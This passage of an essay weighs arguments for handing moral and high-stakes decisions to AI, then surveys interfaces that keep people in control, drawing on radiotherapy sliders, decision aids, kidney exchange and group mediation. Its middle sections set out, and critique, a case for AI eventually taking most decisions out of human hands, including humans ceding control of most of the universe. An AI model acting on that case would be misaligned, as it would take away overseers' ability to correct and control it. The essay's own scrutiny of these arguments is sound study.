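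His reply is weaker for decisions about one's own life, where mistakes mostly affect the person who makes them. The official also needs good reason to believe that the adviser is better. Suppose it is right 85% of the time if it is as good as it seems, but only 50% of the time if it isn't. She should then defer only if she is more than 57% sure that it is as good as it seems. She might be able to get both the right answer and an understanding of it, because an adviser can explain its reasons. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites scholars who want AI advisers to encourage users to reflect rather than settle questions for them.

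A decision that binds other people also requires legitimate authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that knowing better doesn't by itself entitle someone to rule. A doctor may know which diet would be best for her neighbour, but she can't order him to follow it. Similarly, reasoning better about abortion wouldn't entitle an AI, or the company that runs it, to decide a country's abortion law.

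Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people are more likely to do what they have reason to do when they follow it than when they decide for themselves. An AI might meet this standard for building codes. But Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry. People who think a country's moral choices belong to its citizens can appeal to the same exception.

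Authority is harder to establish when people disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from the judgments of a single ethicist. It couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so its advice could only approximate hers. A patient who rejects her principles can reasonably ask why they should decide his treatment. Still, a parliament could authorise an AI to make certain decisions, much as it authorises a central bank to set interest rates, and could later withdraw that authority. Some delegation can therefore be legitimate, though the need for legitimacy counts against taking decisions away from people without their consent.

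Somebody also has to answer for the result. A family that loses its benefits can question an official or vote against the government she works for, but it can't punish an AI. Yet an official who approves decisions she can't assess is accountable only in name. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they barely control. It would be fairer to blame the people who chose the system, set its goals and could have withdrawn it. They can do all of this without reviewing every case.

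### The case for handing decisions over

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. He expects AI to surpass people in three ways:

- **Virtue.** Evolution shaped people without regard to morality, whereas developers can set out to make an AI compassionate and honourable. He sees no clear limit to how far they could go.
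- **Intellect.** Moral decisions often depend on difficult facts, and an AI much more intelligent than people would be right about them more often. His examples include preventing wasteful competition for resources in space and managing the dangers of advanced AI itself.
- **Speed.** If technology advances very quickly, some threats may require a response faster than any person can decide.

He doesn't want AI to preserve today's values. Nearly every past society accepted practices that now seem terrible, such as slavery or torture, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no serious moral mistakes. He suggests we may be neglecting the suffering of wild animals, and may later neglect digital minds (AI systems that can feel). He thinks AI should therefore reason philosophically and change its values when it finds good arguments.

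One proposal is that AI should discover and follow moral truths, if there are any. If there aren't, it should find a compromise between the moral theories that people would accept after ideal reflection. For example, if half of them would care about total happiness, 30% would care only about people who will exist whatever is decided, and 20% would hold a third theory, the AI would decide like a parliament with seats in those proportions.

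Before most important decisions pass to AI, he wants it to meet six conditions:

- **Alignment:** strong evidence that the AI isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** a real interest in moral truth, and a willingness to hold views that people don't.
- **No lock-in:** openness to changing its values in response to new evidence.
- **Coherence:** stable preferences that change only for good reasons.
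- **Intelligence:** enough ability for the decisions it receives, and immense superiority to people before it makes most of them.
- **Testing:** a good record on lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the most important decisions in consultation with AI.

Today's models clearly don't meet the coherence condition, as he acknowledges and the tests of their moral judgments confirm.

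He considers letting people keep the final say and use AI only as an adviser, but compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. The break-even rule implies that such a veto would do harm. People might also reject the AI's most important advice, because the moral mistakes that survive longest tend to be the ones people least want to correct. But unlike in chess, where the result shows who played better, people may be unable to tell whether the person or the AI was wrong in a moral disagreement.

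Bentham's Bulldog has several replies to the objection that handing power to AI would disenfranchise humanity. Most future beings with feelings may be digital, so denying AI power could disenfranchise far more beings than handing it over would. People could also keep control of the solar system and a large share of resources while AI decided what happens in the rest of the universe. And on some moral views, the quality of a decision matters more than who makes it. Voters already leave most decisions to representatives, and few people object that children can't vote.

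The first reply depends on whether AI systems can have feelings, which philosophers and scientists dispute. The last reply works only if deciding well is enough to justify ruling, which Estlund denies. Dividing up the universe is a more promising answer because people would keep the decisions that affect them most. But they would need some way to enforce the agreement against a much more powerful AI.

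His argument also depends heavily on his estimates of what is at stake. He guesses that a future under a moral compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the best one, and that the future he expects under human control would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. If the second figure is exactly 10%, handing over is worthwhile whenever the chance of getting the compromise is above 10%, even if failure leaves nothing of value. Anyone who thinks human control would go moderately well, or that a misaligned AI could produce something much worse than nothing, will need a far higher chance of success. His six conditions are meant to raise that chance before handing over.

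### Could anyone recognise better moral reasoning?

Bentham's Bulldog suggests checking an AI's philosophical aptitude by asking professional philosophers whether it surpasses the best of them, and by designing tests of philosophical skill. Philosophers can probably recognise a valid argument that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. It is less clear that they could recognise a correct moral conclusion that contradicts their strongest convictions, because they might not be able to distinguish it from a clever mistake.

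He discussed this problem with Fin Moorhouse on Forethought's podcast. They considered having AI systems design tests for one another, and training several systems to weigh evidence differently to see whether they reach the same conclusions. Moorhouse doubted that AI systems could evaluate themselves and their successors well enough for this to work. They also discussed the danger that developers would reject moral conclusions that seem strange and so keep the AI's values mediocre. If differently trained systems agree, that is some evidence that their conclusion is right, but they may all make the same mistakes, as they may on factual questions.

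One partial test would be to train an AI only on texts from a period when nearly everyone accepted some practice we now condemn, and see whether it came to reject the practice. Success would show that the AI could go beyond the morality of its training data. But the test assumes our present view is right, and can't show whether the AI would also correct mistakes we still make.

One reader of the essay on Forethought's site asked why an AI aligned with human values would adopt a different morality if it discovered that those values were wrong. An AI loyal to people's present values might refuse to, while one that follows moral truth might act against what people want. The alignment condition would have to specify which kind of AI developers should aim for, and Bentham's Bulldog prefers the kind that follows moral truth.

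Another reader worried that whoever could rewrite the AI's values would control everything it decided. Bentham's Bulldog replied that an AI controlled by a corporation or state presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The reader answered that a company could build a virtuous AI, wait until the AI had power, and then change its values. The essay proposes requiring the leading AI systems of several companies to agree on a plan before governments hand over power. That would make a takeover harder, but the systems would have to remain secure against their own developers for as long as they governed.

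### Handing over some decisions and keeping others

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes that AI manage the urgent risks of advanced AI, including by doing the technical work of making later systems safe. People would keep control of long-term decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space. The AI would also have to keep people's options open.

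The argument that AI should decide because it is faster is strongest for urgent technical problems. People can accept it there without letting AI decide what a good future is. Long-term questions can often wait, so there is less reason to hand them to AI for the sake of speed. If people keep those decisions, they can still choose differently later if the AI turns out to have poor moral judgment.

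The two kinds of decision overlap, though, because forecasts and value choices are hard to separate. Suppose an AI can release a new safety system now, with a 2% risk of disaster, or test it for another year while a rival develops something dangerous. Estimating the risks is technical, but deciding how much risk to accept on everyone's behalf is a value choice. Some urgent decisions may also remove long-term options. If the AI stops a rival by giving one government permanent military superiority, it has partly decided how the Earth will be governed. People would need to limit such actions in advance and require the AI to ask before taking a step they couldn't reverse.

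### Does it matter whether moral questions have answers?

If moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks, an AI could know them better than people do, and Enoch's argument for deferring applies directly. The views people would endorse are then only evidence of what is right. If there are no such answers, Jain and colleagues' argument is much stronger, because people's own values are the only standard. An AI could still help by getting the facts right, pointing out contradictions and predicting what people would think after reflection, but it couldn't show that the values they reach are mistaken.

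Bentham's Bulldog would hand moral decisions to AI whether or not moral truths exist, but for different reasons. If they exist, the AI's main advantage is that it might discover them. Otherwise, it has to combine the values of billions of people, and one reader objected that nobody has enough data about those values. Somebody must also decide whose values count and how much weight to give each view, with no moral truth to settle the question.

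Estlund's objection applies in both cases, since it is that an expert may be right and still not be entitled to rule. People also need someone to hold accountable in either case, and a company that secretly changes an AI's values is equally dangerous in both.

Good moral reasoning may be somewhat easier to recognise if the standard is what people would endorse, because people could hear the AI's reasons, think them over and say whether they agree. But the AI could also talk them into agreeing. In the ChatGPT experiment, the chatbot moved people's judgments in both directions on the same question.

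## Which interfaces keep people in control of value choices?

To make the value choices and leave the rest to a machine, people need a way to tell it what they have decided. An interface might let them move a slider, fill in a questionnaire, answer a question partway through a task, or vote.

### A choice between two treatment plans

The numbers in this example are invented. A patient has throat cancer. Radiotherapy that covers more of the surrounding tissue is more likely to stop the cancer from returning, but also more likely to damage the muscles she uses to swallow. A machine designs two plans and forecasts what would happen to 100 patients like her under each.

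| | Cancer returns | Lasting trouble swallowing |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 40 |
| Plan B | 13 | 20 |

The better plan depends on how bad each outcome would be for her, so she answers a question before the machine recommends anything. If she were certain to have lasting trouble swallowing unless she accepted some risk of the cancer returning, what is the largest risk she would accept? She says 20%, which means she considers a return five times as bad as lasting trouble swallowing.

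The machine counts trouble swallowing as a loss of 1 and a return as a loss of 5. The total loss is 10 × 5 + 40 = 90 for Plan A and 13 × 5 + 20 = 85 for Plan B, so the machine recommends Plan B. If she had said 10%, a return would count as 10, the totals would be 140 for Plan A and 150 for Plan B, and the machine would recommend Plan A. The recommendation switches at 15%.

The patient decides which outcomes matter, how bad they are and whether to accept the result, while the machine designs the plans, forecasts the outcomes and does the arithmetic. If new data show that Plan B leads to 12 returns rather than 13, the machine can recalculate without consulting her, because her priorities haven't changed.

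Suppose she then looks at Plan B, sees three more returns per hundred patients, and wants Plan A. That choice implies that a return is at least 6.7 times as bad as trouble swallowing, which contradicts her first answer. Perhaps 20% didn't express her view well, or perhaps the three extra returns frightened her. The machine can't determine which, but it can show her the conflict and let her change either answer.

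### Moving along a trade-off

Some radiotherapy software lets clinicians explore many plans instead of two. It calculates plans on the "Pareto surface", the set of plans in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. Howard, Meara and colleagues tested a commercial system, Eclipse, in *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)* (2025). Eclipse calculates 3N + 1 plans for N goals, or 46 for the 15 goals in their study.

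The clinician sees a slider for each goal, a map of the radiation dose on the patient's scan, and graphs of the dose to each organ. When she moves a slider to protect the larynx, the software blends plans it has already calculated and immediately updates the map and the range still available on the other sliders. She can also lock a limit, such as the maximum dose to the spinal cord, so that later moves can't exceed it. When she is satisfied, the software converts the result into a plan that the treatment machine can deliver.

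Howard and colleagues used the sliders to re-plan the treatment of ten throat cancer patients. The average dose to the swallowing muscles, the larynx and one of the salivary glands fell by 2.0 to 3.9 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) in treatments that gave the tumour 65 gray. In three patients, coverage of the area that might contain hidden disease fell slightly below its target. Moving the sliders took 27 minutes on average. No oncologist reviewed the plans, and the study can't show whether patients would have swallowed better.

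The sliders are useful only if they show what is possible. When the researchers generated plans for one patient ten times with identical settings, the software showed the dose limit for the upper swallowing muscles as achievable in seven runs and unachievable in three. In those three runs, a clinician would have concluded that she had to exceed the limit and made her value choice from an incomplete set of options.

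Specialists called dosimetrists normally design radiation plans, and physicians approve them. In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017), physicians used the sliders to make new plans themselves for 22 patients they had already treated. The physicians appreciated the control, and their prostate plans gave less high-dose radiation to the bladder and rectum than the dosimetrists' plans had.

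Two weeks later, the physicians compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was which. They preferred the dosimetrist's plan in 12 cases and their own in five, and had no preference in five. The difference could be due to chance, and all the plans were acceptable. Another physician slightly preferred the prostate plans made with the sliders. But if the sliders had captured what the physicians wanted, they should have preferred their own plans more often.

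Clinicians also differ in their judgments. In *Updating approach for lexicographic optimization-based planning to improve cervical cancer plan quality*, two oncologists ranked three plans for each of 20 patients and gave a plan the same rank only 63% of the time. Patients' priorities may also differ from the clinician's, and a slider that only the clinician moves doesn't help patients who want a say. In *Bridging the care gap*, van Hienen, Offermann and colleagues (2024) report that 88.3% of radiotherapy patients preferred to share in decisions, but 23.1% had not experienced a choice at their first appointment.

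Newer software automates different parts of this process. da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans*, want to calculate hundreds of plans while the patient waits, which would speed up the calculation and leave the choice to people. Xie, Palta and colleagues (2026), in *Prescription Tradeoff Decision Support for Pancreas Stereotactic Body Radiation Therapy*, trained an AI on 98 past cases to predict the balance between covering the tumour and protecting nearby organs. Its predictions matched some physicians' plans better than others'. A physician who accepts such a prediction without thinking adopts the priorities of whoever planned the earlier cases.

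### Stating priorities before a recommendation

Many decision aids have patients rate how important considerations such as living longer or avoiding surgery are to them before showing which option fits best. The aid combines these ratings with the known effects of each option. A hospital does something similar when it sets its treatment threshold before seeing any patients.

*Clarifying Values*, a 2021 meta-analysis, covers randomised trials of 43 exercises of this general kind. They reduced the share of people who chose against their own values by four percentage points, so about 25 people must do an exercise for one more to choose in line with their values. This benefit is modest, but the exercises are cheap. The ones that did best used multicriteria decision analysis, in which the user weights each consideration and a formula adds up the results.

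Another approach infers the weights from choices. In adaptive conjoint analysis, the user compares hypothetical treatments, and the computer picks each new comparison based on her earlier answers. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) found that patients who did this made choices that fitted their values better, although they felt no clearer about those values and no less conflicted about the decision.

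Asking people for their priorities before recommending anything prevents the recommendation from influencing those priorities, but people then have to state them before they know what is available. A traveller may set a budget of $150 a night without knowing that $160 would get a much better hotel. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) tested this on 20 students, who read a traveller's profile and chose between a plan that met the original request and one that didn't. In one case, seven out of ten students chose the plan that didn't meet the request, which cost more but offered something better. Only one in ten chose a decoy that a simulated traveller had refused. The study was small, and the students were judging somebody else's priorities, but it suggests that a system should let people revise their limits once they see the options.

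### Showing options without a ranking

In "evaluative AI", the system presents evidence for and against several options without recommending one. The user decides which options to examine and how much weight to give the evidence. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends this approach for experts making important decisions, but acknowledges that it takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

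In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested whether a recommendation changes how people decide. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some participants got no help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Others got a recommendation with an explanation or with tools for exploring alternatives.

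The groups were about equally accurate, but participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to answer that the theme was present, which means more false alarms and fewer misses. Participants who only explored the evidence didn't differ clearly from those without help, though they took 48.5 seconds per case, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

How to balance false alarms against misses is a value choice. An investigator who makes 8 false accusations and misses 12 guilty people is as accurate as one who makes 12 and misses 8 on the same cases, but innocent people are better off with the first. If a recommendation moves an investigator from one pattern to the other, it changes her priorities in practice without anyone deciding to change them. The evidence that leaving out the recommendation prevents this is weaker, because the difference between the shifts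 in the two groups could be due to chance.

A trial with physicians suggests the opposite. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases. Each physician saw one of three kinds of AI advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

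| Advice | Best treatment chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| One recommendation | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% |

Only the difference between showing one recommendation and showing options to avoid was statistically significant. Physicians who always followed the recommendations would have chosen the best treatment just 31.8% of the time. But many physicians who saw a single recommendation used it as a starting point and did well by choosing a treatment close to it. Some who saw several options found the conflicting suggestions frustrating.

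The trial tested medical judgment rather than control over values, because experts' ratings determined which treatment counted as best. The AI also picked the options based only on predicted risk of death. A patient who cares about something else, such as avoiding long-term kidney damage, would also need to see how each option affects it.

Recommendations can also give people more options to choose from. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), people chose investment funds with two kinds of assistant, one that recommended funds and one that built on their own reasoning. Some felt that the recommending assistant shut them out of the decision, and felt more in control with the other. But the recommending assistant was better at suggesting funds they had not thought of. A system could get some of both benefits by suggesting new options with their consequences and leaving the comparison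 to the user.

### Marking a value choice and asking

An AI agent that carries out a long task will meet value choices that nobody foresaw. It can stop, tell the user that the next step depends on what she cares about, describe the options and continue once she answers. Tomašev and colleagues propose this for tasks where success is a matter of preference, such as designing a logo. They also propose that the agent question instructions that are permitted but ambiguous, though they don't test either idea.

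An agent that asks about everything will soon get careless answers, as happened with Claude Code's permission requests. One solution is to ask only when the answer could change the result. In the cancer example, suppose the patient knows only that her answer is between 18% and 30%. Plan B is better across that whole range, so the machine doesn't need to ask her for an exact number. If her range is 10% to 20%, it includes the switching point of 15%, so she should think about it more.

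Forethought's draft guidance, *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), calls for the AI to ask about the user's situation, suggest options she has missed and point out when a decision deserves more time or more people. The AI should recommend something if she asks and it knows enough, but leave the decision to her.

The guidance also covers considerations the user didn't ask about. In one example, an aide to a US senator asks which health bills to prioritise, given what can pass and what voters will like. The AI answers, then says it will "flag separately" that a bill on pandemic preparedness could matter enormously, although it fits neither criterion. The aide can see that this is a different kind of advice and can ignore it.

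When the author tried such scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the models often analyzed the decision in detail without asking whether the user had framed it well. The author spent only a couple of days on the draft, calls its conclusions very tentative and did not test it on users.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores AI assistants on similar behaviour. An assistant loses eight points for making an important decision for the user or pushing hard for one option, four for subtly steering the user, and two for not telling the user that the decision is theirs. A developer could avoid the last penalty by adding "it's up to you" to every answer, but that wouldn't help a user already steered by the rest of the answer.

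### Setting values as a group

When a decision affects many people, the system has to combine their priorities. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues did this for a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff repeatedly chose which of two organisations should receive a donation, given facts such as the distance and the local poverty rate. The system used these choices to model each participant's priorities. For every new donation, each model ranks the possible organisations, and a voting rule combines the rankings into a shortlist for the staff member who sends out the food.

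The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and gave the staff the most weight. Lee and colleagues report that the method distributed food more fairly and seemed fairer to participants. It also revealed inconsistencies in the charity's earlier decisions. But few people took part, and an organisation with thousands of members couldn't interview them all this way.

Rachel Freedman and colleagues used the public's priorities in kidney exchange, where patients whose relatives can't donate to them swap donors. An algorithm finds the largest number of transplants, but several sets of swaps often tie for the most. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, members of the public repeatedly chose between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. The researchers used these choices to estimate a weight for each type of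 patient, and applied the weights only to break ties. In simulations, this changed who received a kidney without reducing the number of transplants.

Such weights may be unstable. In a later study by Kyle Boerstler and colleagues (2024), participants answered the same questions about who should receive a kidney in ten sessions over two weeks. They changed their answers to the controversial questions about 10% to 18% of the time. A single survey would not have revealed these changes. Even if the public's weights were stable, a patient who drinks could still ask why the public is entitled to rank him lower.

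Groups can also agree on a text instead of weights. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine and tested it with thousands of people in Britain. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. The AI drafts several statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and presents the one likely to have the most support. The members criticise it, and the AI revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

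This leaves people more control than a formula does, because they can read the statement and object to it. But the AI aims for wide support, and a vague statement can get it by leaving out whatever the members disagree about. For example, everybody may support "The city should have affordable and attractive housing" even if they disagree about whether to build on the park.

### How people lose control

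All of these designs assume that people already have priorities, but people sometimes form them while answering a question, and the way it is posed affects the priorities they form. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first but demanded a higher price to sell the second. Those people would have received the first bet from an interface based on choices but the second from one based on prices.

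Interfaces should let people who haven't decided leave the question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who could see an AI's advice were much less willing to withhold judgment. Paying them for accuracy made them override the advice more often but didn't remove this effect. If the same happens with value choices, people will commit to priorities they don't really have.

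Defaults also influence choices. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found in 2003 that 42% of participants agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in and 82% when they had to opt out. A slider's starting position is also a default. The Eclipse software calculates its options around an existing plan, and Howard and colleagues moved only nine of their 15 sliders. Whoever made the starting plan will have more influence over the result when a clinician is in a hurry.

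The wording of an option can also affect whether people choose it. One decision aid helps people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of cancer, decide whether to have a hysterectomy or take daily aspirin. According to *Optimizing risk‐reducing surgery and aspirin decision aids for Lynch syndrome carriers*, the idea of "doing nothing" provoked strong emotions in interviews. For many patients, "continuing with regular check-ups" might describe the same option, and more of them would probably choose it under that name.

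An AI adviser may also push its own values. In another of Forethought's examples, an executive at OpenAI asks how to divide computing power between teams. Ideally, the AI recommends favouring the AI safety team and admits that its reasons are partly the benefits to society rather than the company's near-term priorities. When the executive rejects the advice, the AI disagrees once more and then helps him do what he wants. Because he knows the AI's reasons, he can discount its advice, but he has still heard one side of the argument twice. If every company consults the same model, it will push them all in the same direction.

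Finally, an organisation may leave a value choice to whoever is reviewing. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with marking experience to check an AI's marks on two sets of 41 student answers in 20 minutes. Most began by re-marking everything, which they found frustrating and inefficient.

The people checking results disagreed about what to look for instead. Some wanted to find undeserved marks. One cared more about students who might fail because of strict marking, reasoning that "too many points do not hurt the student". Nobody had told them which mistakes mattered most, so a student's result could depend on who checked it.

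The participants then designed their own interfaces on paper. All four groups sorted the answers so that reviewers could concentrate on the important ones, and two removed the button for accepting or rejecting each mark because it encouraged people to mark everything again. Faas and colleagues didn't test whether these designs help reviewers catch more errors. A university that used them would first have to decide which errors are important, because the sorting depends on that decision.

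### Testing for real control

Most people like having control, but a high rating for an interface is poor evidence that it gives them control. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), people played a cooking game with AI partners, some of which they could adjust, for example by telling them to deliver more dishes. They rated the adjustable partners as more effective even when performance was the same. In the negotiation game in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 107 people preferred an AI that advised them and 47 preferred one that negotiated for them, although letting it negotiate produced the best results. Those who preferred advice may have valued making their own decisions for its own sake, which is reasonable. But a company could exploit the same preference by adding sliders that hardly affect anything. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) warns that AI can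 preserve the appearance of choice while weakening people's ability to choose.

Yılmaz and colleagues found the opposite combination, in which patients' choices fitted their values better but they didn't feel any clearer. A designer who kept only features that made people feel better would have discarded that exercise.

Researchers can test control directly by assigning participants their priorities. They could tell half of them that a return of the cancer is five times as bad as trouble swallowing and the other half that it is ten times as bad. If the interface works, the first half should end up with Plan B and the second with Plan A. If most people in both halves end up with the same plan, something other than their priorities is determining the choice. Researchers can score these value choices because they know what each participant is trying to achieve.

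Another test is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or the starting position of a slider. Suppose 60% of people choose Plan B when the slider starts there and 40% choose it when it starts at Plan A. If the researchers assigned the starting positions at random, the position determined the choice for at least one person in five.

Researchers can also ask people to choose again later without telling them which option they picked the first time, as Müller and colleagues did. Some people will have changed their minds for good reasons, so the rate of repeated choices needs a baseline, such as how often people repeat a choice they made from a plain list.

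Researchers could test how well a feeling of control indicates actual control by giving some participants a slider that does nothing and telling them so afterwards. If these participants feel as much in control as people with a working slider, satisfaction surveys can't show whether an interface gives people actual control.
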